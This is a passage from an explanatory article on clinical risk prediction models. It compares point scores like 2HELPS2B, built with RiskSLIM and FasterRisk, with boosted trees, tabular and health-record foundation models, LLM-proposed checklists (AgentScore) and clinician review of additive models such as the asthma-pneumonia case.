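The score's AUC was lower than the others' by more than chance would explain. But the main purpose was to identify patients who could safely do without long monitoring, and the score found about 150 more of them than the neural network did, with the same proportion of mistakes. However, some of the recordings had been used to build the original score, which may have favoured it. The neural network also worked from findings that human readers had already named, so the study provides little evidence of how well a network would do with the raw recordings.

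### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Since then, the strongest alternatives on tabular data (rows and columns) have often been boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many decision trees. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model uses them. In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), which used 74 facts about surgical patients, the best boosted trees had an AUC of 0.849. Logistic regression and random forests (averages of many separate trees) scored between 0.809 and 0.821.

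Tabular foundation models, a newer option, are large neural networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables to learn how columns tend to relate to outcomes. A hospital supplies its own table of past patients and the new patient's details, and the network returns a risk in one pass, without being fitted to the hospital's data. TabPFN, the best known, is about as opaque as a model can be, because each estimate depends on both the network and the whole table of past patients. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) lists 45 tabular foundation models and reports that the third version of TabPFN accepts tables of up to a million rows.

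TabPFN does well on general benchmarks, but its record on clinical data is more mixed. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN across 49 data sets from many fields, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) tested version 2.5 on 12 tasks, mostly about cancer. It beat the best established method on two and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. The best established method was a form of boosted trees on 11 tasks and was never logistic regression.

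TabPFN's advantage seems to be greatest with few patients. In a small study, *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.728 for logistic regression with the same ten variables. The results varied a good deal between subsets of the patients, so the true gap could be much smaller. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the third version of TabPFN with XGBoost on eight medical data sets. TabPFN was ahead by 0.014 to 0.016 on small diabetes and heart disease data sets, but behind by about 0.03 on two large collections of intensive care records.

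In the 48 main scenarios of Ebrahim's simulation, the newest TabPFN was as well calibrated as the corrected logistic regression in 44 and better calibrated in four. All four had 200 patients, about six of whom had the outcome. In a further 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the three foundation models were clearly better calibrated in 25% to 38%, mostly those with few patients and many variables, and clearly worse in none. Foundation models therefore improve calibration when data are scarce, but neither approach was dependable at low event rates. When 3% of patients had the outcome, both approaches produced a well-calibrated model no more than half the time, even with 3,000 patients.

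Few of these studies include a model that a clinician could read. They mostly compare boosted trees and foundation models with each other, and their logistic regressions often have far too many variables to follow. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 transparent methods on 216 data sets from various fields. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities. The ranking was harder to predict for yes-or-no outcomes, which include most clinical risks. A hospital therefore can't assume that the transparent form that works best elsewhere will be best for its own problem.

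### Models that use the whole health record

Opaque models have a clearer lead when they can use a patient's entire record. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) rebuilt 12 methods and tested them on hospital records from Boston and Chicago. The best was XGBoost with a table that summarised every code in the record over several periods and had almost six million columns for the Boston data. Its average AUC on ten clinical tasks in Boston was 0.860, compared with 0.805 for XGBoost with a short list of variables chosen for their clinical relevance.

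Since both versions used the same kind of model, most of that gap probably comes from the extra information. The gap also varied greatly by task. The short list scored only about 0.02 lower at predicting low blood sodium or low platelets within a day or two, but 0.13 lower at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The blood results probably depend on a few recent measurements, while a return to hospital can depend on years of history that no short list captures. Pollet and McDermott also tried logistic regression on the enormous table, and it scored just 0.689. That score is not a fair measure of how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model, because nobody could read a formula with six million weights.

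Other developers train neural networks on millions of records to predict what will happen next, then adapt them to particular outcomes. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested six of these networks on 14 tasks at Columbia University's hospital in New York. The best network, MOTOR, had an average AUC of 0.79. The best of four conventional models (two logistic regressions and two sets of boosted trees) averaged 0.76. On individual tasks, there were large differences in both directions.

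| Outcome | Best conventional model | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|
| New type 2 diabetes | 0.714 | 0.809 |
| New high blood pressure | 0.731 | 0.774 |
| Death in hospital | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.765 | 0.780 |
| Stroke | 0.882 | 0.876 |
| Schizophrenia after another psychosis | 0.807 | 0.759 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.720 | 0.619 |

These networks tend to do worse on rare conditions, perhaps because their training data contain too few cases. Results for rare diseases are also unstable. MOTOR was far ahead for coeliac disease in New York, at 0.789 against 0.581. But in a benchmark built from Stanford records, which *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces, a similar network scored 0.557 for the same disease and logistic regression scored 0.758. On that benchmark, the network averaged 0.824 for outcomes such as admission to intensive care, against 0.719 for logistic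 regression, but 0.707 for new diagnoses, against 0.749.

Jeanselme and colleagues found two further weaknesses. When few labelled patients were available to adapt the networks, MOTOR still ranked patients better than the conventional models, but its average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the conventional models. A network trained on Stanford's records also did worse in New York than both the same network trained locally and the conventional models.

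### Whether the gain would change a decision

The AUC counts every pair of one patient who has a seizure and one who doesn't equally, but a decision depends on which side of a threshold a patient falls. Suppose a hospital monitors everyone with a seizure risk of at least 5%. One model gives 30% to a patient who goes on to have a seizure and 40% to one who doesn't. A second model, otherwise identical, reverses the two figures. Its AUC is better, but the hospital would still monitor both patients. If the figures were 4% and 6%, the reversal would change which patient the hospital monitored. This is how 2HELPS2B could have a lower AUC than the neural network and still identify more low-risk patients.

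A gap of 0.02 may also be due to chance. Pollet and McDermott roughly estimate the uncertainty in an AUC as 1 / (2√N), where N is the number of patients with the outcome or the number without it, whichever is smaller. If N is 150, the standard error could be as large as 0.04. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because an unusual group of patients affects both. That is why Struck and colleagues could be confident about a gap of 0.02 with fewer than 500 seizures.

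Even a real difference in accuracy between two models may not hold at another hospital. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports that TabPFN had a much higher AUC than XGBoost on patients from the original hospital (0.964 vs. 0.890). On patients from elsewhere, XGBoost had the higher AUC (0.912 vs. 0.858), but this group was small enough that the confidence intervals overlapped.

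Some gains look large enough to matter. For cancer, *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that networks trained on health records predicted the disease three years ahead at least as well as XGBoost did one year ahead. Two more years could allow doctors to offer screening while a tumour is still treatable. For acute kidney injury, *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* found that TabPFN had a higher net benefit than the other models across a broad range of thresholds. Net benefit weighs cases found against false alarms, which makes it better evidence than an AUC alone, but this result comes from past records and doesn't show that doctors would have treated anyone differently.

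Developers can measure how much accuracy a transparent model loses on their own problem by fitting it and an opaque model to the same data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one and measuring how much each step improves performance. If the opaque model is ahead by 0.01 and moves few patients across the threshold, there is little reason to accept its opacity. If it is ahead by 0.10, as MOTOR nearly was for diabetes, the transparent model is probably missing important information. Developers may be able to identify that information and add it as a named variable. If they can't, they have to choose between a model that clinicians can check and one that ranks patients substantially better.

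## Building a point score step by step

Struck and colleagues built the seizure score 2HELPS2B in 2017. They defined an outcome, chose and simplified the findings, fitted whole-number points and converted the total into a risk. Some of their decisions limit what a doctor can learn from the score but don't appear in the finished table.

### Defining the outcome and the patients

Many seizures in very ill patients cause no obvious movements, so doctors can detect them only with an EEG. Struck and colleagues wanted a quick way to identify patients who needed longer EEG monitoring or might benefit from treatment. They used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients, collected over three years at three American hospitals. They excluded planned admissions for epilepsy monitoring and recordings shorter than six hours, and advise caution when using the score on shorter recordings.

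The outcome was any seizure during the recording, with or without visible signs. The database did not include the length of each recording, so the risk has no fixed time limit. A 27% risk means a 27% chance of a seizure during a recording of at least six hours. A patient monitored for three days has more time to have one than a patient monitored for eight hours. Ustun and Rudin instead describe the outcome as a seizure within the next 24 hours. The 2017 account is probably more reliable, since it lists the missing durations as a limitation.

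When a doctor calculates the score also matters. Struck and colleagues suggest calculating it at the first EEG reading, usually within half an hour, and updating it after six to eight hours. They cite earlier research in which about 68% of EEG abnormalities had appeared by the first reading and 95% by the second. An early score can therefore be too low because a finding has not appeared yet.

### Choosing and simplifying the findings

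The developers considered 24 candidate variables, including EEG patterns, history of seizures and the main diagnosis, such as stroke or infection. They chose variables that were common enough in the database and that earlier research had linked to seizures. Most of the team were doctors, and their knowledge mattered here because a computer search can only select from the variables that people supply.

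The researchers first examined each variable alone. Seizures occurred in 69% of recordings with brief rhythmic discharges (short runs of rhythmic activity), but in only 7% of recordings from patients with bleeding around the brain. These percentages can't be turned directly into points, because a patient with one abnormal pattern often has another, and adding their separate effects would count some of the same information twice. The points have to come from a model that includes all the findings together.

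To keep the score short, the developers merged findings that carried a similar risk and rarely occurred together. One item in 2HELPS2B covers three patterns: sharp waves that repeat on one side of the brain, slow rhythmic waves on one side, and sharp waves that repeat independently on both sides. A doctor gives one point for any of them, even though seizures occurred in 44% of recordings with the first pattern and 28% of those with each of the others.

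The developers also had to turn measurements into yes-or-no findings. To classify repeating patterns by frequency, they tried cut points every 0.5 Hz (cycles per second) from 0.5 to 3 Hz and kept 2 Hz, which predicted seizures best. Choosing the best of several cut points can make a score look slightly better than it is, because the chosen one may have done best partly by chance. Struck and colleagues describe this step as part of preparing the data, apparently before they set any recordings aside for testing, so their test results may be a little too favourable.

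### Fitting whole-number points

The computer search that chose the items and points, RiskSLIM, looks for the score that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × k

Here n is the number of recordings, and yᵢ is 1 if recording i contains a seizure and −1 if it does not. The total sᵢ is a starting value plus the points for the findings in that recording. C is the penalty for each of the k variables with nonzero points. For 2HELPS2B, the points had to be whole numbers from −10 to 10, and k could be at most six.

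The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which measures how badly the predicted risks fit what happened. If a patient has a seizure, the loss is 0.11 when the predicted risk was 90%, 0.69 when it was 50% and 2.30 when it was 10%. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The average loss is low only when the predicted risks are about the right size and in the right order, so minimising it tends to improve both calibration and discrimination.

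The second part makes the score shorter. C is the amount of fit that the developers would give up to remove one variable. If they already know the maximum number of items they want, they can set C close to zero and rely on the limit of six to keep the score short. Ustun and Rudin set C to one millionth in their experiments.

Developers can add other requirements, such as allowing no more than three cut points for age or including one variable only if another is also included. For 2HELPS2B, the direction of each item had to agree with medical knowledge, so an earlier seizure, for example, could not lower the predicted risk.

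### Why rounding can spoil a regression

A simpler approach is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose the starting value is −2 and a patient has only the last three findings. The regression gives a total of −1.15 and a risk of 24%. The rounded score gives those findings no points, so the total stays at −2 and the risk is 12%.

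Developers can keep small weights from rounding to zero by multiplying all the weights before rounding, as in SAPS II. But they must then adjust the formula that converts the total to risk. If they multiply everything by five and put the new total into the old formula, a total of −1 becomes −5, and the predicted risk falls from 27% to 0.7%. A total of 1 becomes 5, and the risk rises from 73% to 99.3%. The patients stay in the same order, so a developer who checks only the AUC will not notice the error.

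Ustun and Rudin found this pattern in data on 961 patients with breast lesions. A five-item score made by multiplying and rounding had an AUC of 0.846, compared with 0.843 for RiskSLIM. Its average calibration error was 16.2%, compared with 5.0% for RiskSLIM.

Re-estimating the risks after rounding can correct much of the error that rounding introduces. CHADS2 avoids the problem in a similar way, because the risk for each total comes from observed strokes. When Ustun and Rudin refitted the conversion from points to risk for some of their rounded scores, the predictions moved closer to the observed rates. However, refitting could not restore findings that rounding had removed, and in some cases patients with a higher total still had a lower observed risk.

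### Why the exact search is hard

RiskSLIM avoids these rounding problems, but it has to choose from a huge number of possible scores. There are 134,596 ways to choose six variables from 24. Each variable can then have any of 20 point values, from −10 to 10 without zero, which makes about 8.6 trillion scores, not counting scores with fewer variables or different starting values.

Ordinary regression can adjust its weights in tiny steps that reduce the loss until no step helps, so it doesn't need to try every possibility. Whole-number weights can't change in tiny steps, and the best whole-number score may not be the one closest to the best regression. Finding the best whole-number score is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly.

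RiskSLIM saves time by ruling out many scores at once. It divides the possible scores into groups and calculates the lowest loss that any score in each group could have. If that loss is higher than the loss of the best score found so far, it discards the group. When no groups remain, the developers have proof that no better score exists within the limits they set. In an artificial problem with 20 variables and 50,000 patients, RiskSLIM found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours. An older version of the technique still had a poor score after six hours.

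In practice, RiskSLIM can't always prove that its score is the best possible. Ustun and Rudin ran it for 20 minutes on each of six real data sets, and it proved this for its five-item score on two of them. On the other four, it showed only that the quantity it was minimising was within 3.5% to 28% of the best possible value. The proof also covers only the data used to build the score, so another score might do better on new patients.

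### The six items and the risk table

The finished score has five EEG items and one from the patient's history.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves (epileptiform discharges) | 1 |
| Any of the three merged patterns, on one side of the brain or independently on both | 1 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern ("plus" features) | 1 |
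| Any earlier seizure, recent or long ago | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The name 2HELPS2B is a memory aid for the items: 2 H(z), Epileptiform, Lateralised, Plus, Seizure and 2 points for Brief discharges. Three of the items can describe the same pattern, so sharp waves that repeat on one side faster than 2 Hz, with extra fast activity on top, score three points by themselves.

The published risks follow a simple formula, where s is the patient's score:

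p = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − s))

A score of 0 gives a seizure risk of about 5%, and the risk reaches 50% at a score of 3. Each point multiplies the odds (the chance of a seizure divided by the chance of none) by about 2.7. For example, going from one point to two raises the odds from 0.14 to 0.37 and the risk from 12% to 27%. Brief rhythmic discharges are worth two points, so they multiply the odds by about 7.4.

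Suppose a woman in intensive care is confused after an infection. Her EEG shows sharp waves repeating once a second on the left side, which add one point, and isolated spikes, which add another. A seizure ten years ago, noted in her records, adds a third. The sharp waves repeat too slowly to earn the frequency point, and she has no plus features or brief rhythmic discharges. Her score is 3, so her estimated risk is 1 / (1 + exp(0)), or 50%.

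Because points must be whole numbers, each item in the score must multiply or divide the odds by 2.7, 7.4, 20 or a higher power of 2.7. If a finding really multiplies the odds by 1.6, the developers have to leave it out or give it too much weight.

### What the short score gave up

Struck and colleagues compared 2HELPS2B with two elastic-net regressions. One had the same limits as 2HELPS2B, while the other could use any number of variables and fractional weights. The team split the data at random into five parts, fitted each model to four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part.

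| | 2HELPS2B | Regression with the same limits | Regression without the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 6 | At most 6 | 21 |
| AUC | 0.819 | 0.821 | 0.837 |
| Average calibration error | 2.7% | 8.9% | 2.0% |

The regression with the same limits ranked patients about as well as 2HELPS2B, but its risks were much less accurate. An error of 8.9 percentage points is large when only about 13% of recordings contain a seizure. The comparison is a good argument against careless rounding, but re-estimating the risks after rounding might have removed much of the difference in accuracy.

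Comparison with the regression without limits shows more clearly how much accuracy the short score loses. Among 1,000 pairs of patients, one with a seizure and one without, the larger model would rank about 18 more pairs correctly than the short score. Its calibration was also slightly better, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The short score was slightly less accurate, but doctors could add it up in their heads instead of entering 21 variables into a computer.

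The doctors later asked for an even shorter score, with at most four items and further limits to reduce the number of patterns a reader had to check. Ustun and Rudin report that the best such score had an AUC of 0.801 and a calibration error of 2.5%. A fifth item raised the AUC to 0.816, but it could require the reader to check the frequency of every pattern, and the team decided the gain was too small to justify this. The other methods that met all the limits had AUCs of only about 0.73 to 0.75. A team that tried only those methods could have wrongly concluded that a four-item score had to be much less accurate.

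### Where predicted and observed risks differ

An average calibration error can hide larger errors at particular scores. For 2HELPS2B, the predicted and observed risks in the development data were as follows.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | Over 95% |
| Observed risk | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% | 92% |
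| 95% confidence interval | 2–3% | 10–13% | 31–37% | 46–57% | 63–78% | 71–99% | 77–100% |
| Recordings | 3,112 | 1,607 | 650 | 248 | 87 | 28 | 10 |

The recordings in the table add up to 5,742, but Struck and colleagues say they used 5,427 and do not explain the difference.

The clearest problem is at a score of two points, where the predicted risk is 27% but 34% of recordings contained a seizure. The confidence interval starts at 31%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The formula predicts that about 175 of the 650 recordings with this score would contain a seizure, but about 220 did. A doctor who would give a drug at a risk of 30% would withhold it based on the predicted risk but give it based on the observed risk. At zero points, the score slightly overestimates the risk.

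The formula makes these errors because it multiplies the odds by the same amount for every point. In the data, each of the first two points multiplied the odds by roughly four, while each of the next two multiplied them by just over two. A hospital could use the observed rates instead, which would work well for low scores. But only ten recordings had a score of 6 and none had a score of 7, so the formula may be more dependable at those scores. All these figures come from the hospitals where the team developed the score, and researchers have since tested it on new patients.

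### Faster ways to find a score

FasterRisk, which Rudin also helped to develop, omits the proof to run faster. It begins with ordinary fractional weights and adds one variable at a time, keeping the ten best combinations at each stage. Next, it swaps individual variables to find other combinations that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies each set of weights by up to 20 different numbers, rounds the results and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

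FasterRisk multiplies the model's coefficients before rounding them to points. Unlike careless rounding, it then divides the total by the same multiplier before converting it to a risk. A point can therefore be worth less than it is in 2HELPS2B. In one FasterRisk score for breast cancer, each point multiplies the odds by about 1.36. Smaller steps allow finer distinctions between findings, but the points in this score range from −5 to 4, which makes them harder to add mentally.

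Liu and colleagues tested FasterRisk on six data sets, where it had higher AUCs than RiskSLIM. RiskSLIM finished within the 15-minute limit on the breast lesion data, but on the other data sets with reported times, it finished only the shortest scores. FasterRisk still had higher AUCs when they gave RiskSLIM an hour. But most of the data sets were for non-medical tasks, such as predicting income and identifying poisonous mushrooms.

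FasterRisk can miss the best score because it adds variables one by one. If two findings are useful only together, it may drop both before trying the pair. But it gives clinicians many good scores to choose from. Two of its breast cancer scores had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test patients, but one included an oval shape and the other an extra cut point for age. A clinician could choose the one whose items are easier to assess or make more medical sense.

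### Scores proposed by language models

RiskSLIM and FasterRisk can use only the variables in the table they receive. If a rise in a blood test matters more than its latest value, someone has to think of adding the rise as a variable. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses language models to propose such variables. Its system, AgentScore, builds checklists of up to six rules, each worth one point.

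The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the language model. It receives summary statistics and descriptions of the data, but no individual patient records, and proposes rules in a fixed format, such as a threshold, a ratio of two measurements or a change over time. Ordinary software then tests each rule on patient data and discards any that have an AUC below 0.60 or nearly duplicate another rule. The language model checks whether the remaining rules make medical sense and suggests combinations, which the software tests. The finished checklist works without a language model.

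One checklist predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. It gives one point if lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its best in five years, and one for long courses of intravenous antibiotics. It also gives one point if lung function is at or below 50% of the expected value and another if it is at or below 30%, so a patient at or below 30% gets two points.

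Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. Logistic regression averaged 0.72. A language model working without the data checks reached only 0.59, so the checks made a large difference.

The comparison disadvantaged the older methods because the researchers limited their weights to −1, 0 and 1. Under that limit, RiskSLIM could not have produced 2HELPS2B, which gives two points for brief rhythmic discharges. When FasterRisk could choose from AgentScore's rules, its average rose to 0.69. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also report that AgentScore ranked intensive care patients at a second hospital better than SAPS I did, but SAPS I dates from 1984 and was succeeded by SAPS II.

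AgentScore's risk estimates are a more serious weakness. In its tests, it uses the share of rules a patient meets as the predicted risk, so a patient who meets three of six rules has a predicted risk of 50%. Only 5.4% of its patients with atrial fibrillation died in hospital. The share of rules can rank patients, but a doctor should not read it as a probability. To get probabilities, a hospital would first have to work out the observed risk for each point total.

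Missing data can also make a patient's score falsely low. If AgentScore lacks a measurement, such as an important blood test result, and cannot estimate it reliably, it treats any rule based on that measurement as unmet and gives no point.

A bad rule may also seem convincing because it resembles familiar medical reasoning. The check for medical sense relies on a language model too, so it may share the mistakes of the model that proposed the rule. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn that AgentScore may miss relationships that the language model does not propose and may learn biases from past care. In their survey, 18 clinicians compared its checklists with FasterRisk's scores and preferred the checklists in 81% of comparisons. But the researchers had told them to assume the two were equally accurate, so the survey measured which format they preferred, not whether they could spot a bad rule.

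## Having clinicians review the model before it is used

Clinicians can check a transparent model's estimates one at a time, or they can review the whole model once, before anyone uses it, and correct the parts that make no medical sense. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, favour the second approach because clinicians often don't have time to verify an explanation for every prediction. In a single review, clinicians can find faults that affect every patient of a certain kind, including some that a test on past patients would miss, but they can't find a wrong entry in one patient's record.

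Reviews of this kind by clinicians seem to be rare. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, examined 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Only 16 reported any method for explaining the model, and none tested its explanations thoroughly with clinicians. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in a paper on an interpretable model of 3-day intensive care unit readmission, also note that few studies of transparent models have clinicians inspect the resulting model.

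### The asthma and pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

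Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules. According to one of them, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who came to hospital with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to decide whom to admit, and it would have recommended sending these patients home, even though they had survived because of intensive care.

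The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. The networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk, for example, because doctors treated them aggressively. The researchers went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

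Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pair terms to 14,199 patients from the project. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two others that the project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, suggests that the 1990s network had probably also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew, because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them.

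The readable model cost no accuracy here. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

### What a risk function can reveal

The risk function for asthma has just two levels, and a reviewer can see at once that the level for "yes" is below zero.

A variable that records a treatment needs similar care. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke that gives a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs a five-year risk of 11%. If she is recorded as not taking the drugs, with everything else the same, her predicted risk falls to 8%. The drugs are unlikely to be causing the difference. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't otherwise include.

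Codes for missing data can also distort a curve. In the pneumonia data, a result of 0 for blood urea, a test of kidney function, meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The curve gives these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. At a hospital that tests everyone, this information would disappear. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients because staff had entered every rate between 40 and 120 as 0. The heart rate curve still covers that range, so a hospital that entered a normal rate of 80 would get a value that isn't based on any recorded rates between 40 and 120.

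Small samples can also produce odd shapes. The predicted risk drops after age 100, but very few patients were older than 95. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random samples of the patients, and the results at these ages varied enough to be consistent with no drop. The predicted risk also jumps slightly at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 was more stable and may be real, since retirement can change people's activity and health insurance. The jump at 86 could be due to chance, or doctors may treat patients over 85 differently.

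Some curves make sense only together. Hegselmann and colleagues' model had one curve for a patient's total score on a scale of consciousness and others for the eye, speech and movement scores that make up the total. The patient's level of consciousness affected the risk through all of these curves, so judging one alone could mislead a reviewer. Large models are even harder to review, such as the one Caruana and colleagues also built to predict return to hospital, which had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms in models of that size by importance, so reviewers will probably never look at most of them.

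### Keeping, deleting or editing a term

In an invented example, a man with asthma has pneumonia, and the hospital admits patients whose risk of death is above 8%. Everything about him except his asthma gives a total of −2.2 on the log-odds scale, which is a 10% risk. The asthma term subtracts 0.5 from that total.

| Choice | Asthma term | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the term | −0.5 | 6% | The hospital sends him home |
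| Delete it | 0 | 10% | The hospital admits him |
| Edit it to show a higher risk | +0.5 | 15% | The hospital admits him, but the size of the increase is a guess |

Deleting a term from an additive model is simple. Caruana and colleagues centre each term's curve so that its average effect across patients is zero, which means removing a term leaves the average prediction about right. Removing asthma from the data and refitting the model is riskier. They warn that the remaining curves can change when a related variable is removed, so the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease might come to reflect part of the asthma pattern.

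A model that keeps the term can predict accurately and still harm patients. Suppose 1,000 patients like this man came to the hospital in the past, and 60 died despite intensive care. An estimate of 6% is perfectly calibrated, and a test on other past patients would confirm it. But suppose 150 of the 1,000 would have died if they had been sent home. If the hospital uses the model to send the next 1,000 home, 90 more of them will die than if they had received intensive care. As van Geloven and colleagues explain, such a model estimates the risk under current care, and that risk may be low because the care is good.

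In this example, the extra deaths would at least show that the predictions were wrong, but a model can also cause deaths that match its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC stays the same or rises.

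Keeping the asthma term is reasonable if the estimate won't affect the treatment that produced the pattern. For example, a hospital should keep it when predicting deaths among patients it has already admitted and is giving its usual care.

Point scores need the same review. 2HELPS2B gives one point for an earlier seizure. If many of the patients with earlier seizures were taking drugs to prevent another, that point reflects their risk with treatment and may be too low for someone who has stopped taking the drugs.

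### Can doctors read the curves?

Hegselmann and colleagues tested this with 12 doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of a German university hospital. They built an additive model that uses the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict death in hospital, then chose eight of its risk functions, four with one variable and four with two. Half of the eight fitted medical knowledge and half contradicted it. After watching a ten-minute video, the doctors answered questions about each function, including 30 yes-or-no statements across the eight functions, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30.

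The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly, and their median confidence was "certain". Guessing would have scored 50%, so they did about as well as if they had known two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. Specialists did best, at 89%, and residents worst, at 78%. This is a good result for doctors new to these graphs, but a reviewer who is certain and wrong about one statement in six could still approve a bad curve.

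The doctors also hardly agreed on whether to include each function in the model. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some accepted many functions and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only those that matched their knowledge. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it specified that the model would predict death in hospital but not what decision the prediction would guide. The asthma case shows how much the choice to include a function depends on that decision.

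Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that functions with complex shapes are harder to interpret. Doctors complained about curves that rose and fell with small changes in a measurement, two-variable terms with faint effects, and strange results at extreme values. The evidence comes mainly from these comments, since the share of correct answers was similar for one-variable and two-variable functions.

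Making the model small enough to review also reduced its accuracy.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 714 | 0.872 |
| Best neural network from an earlier study | Full time series | 0.870 |
| Additive model that the doctors reviewed | 34 | 0.850 |
| Logistic regression | 714 | 0.848 |
| Logistic regression | 34 | 0.794 |

The additive model matched the neural network only when it used all 714 inputs, and nobody could review that many curves in a reasonable time. Almost all of the drop in performance came from using fewer inputs. Reducing the pair terms from 561 to 34 made almost no difference.

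### Tools for editing curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program developed with doctors and data scientists that lets people edit an additive model on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, set it to zero or make it rise or fall steadily. The program shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy, overall and among the patients affected, and what else those patients have in common. It also keeps a history of the edits, where users can record their reasons.

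One of the doctors used it on a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F (35.6°C) and was lower at 95°F, which made no physiological sense, so the doctor smoothed out the peak. The risk also dipped between 103°F and 104°F. The doctor suspected that colleagues were delaying treatment to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, and flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were.

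For breathing rate, the team considered a straight line and rejected it. The curve had a flat stretch at moderately high rates, and the doctor recognised children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The team used a monotonic constraint instead, which allows a curve to rise or stay level but never fall. GAM Changer finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values with more patients. Suppose the curve is at 0.4 for one range, with 300 patients, and drops to 0.2 for the next, with 100. The program sets both to their weighted average:

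(300 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.35

Some of the doctor's other choices are more debatable. Very low blood pressure readings were rare and often errors, but the doctor raised the model's risk estimate for them because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. That preference belongs in the decision threshold. If the risk curve includes it, the model's output is no longer purely an estimate of risk, and a clinician who also uses a cautious threshold will account for the same concern twice.

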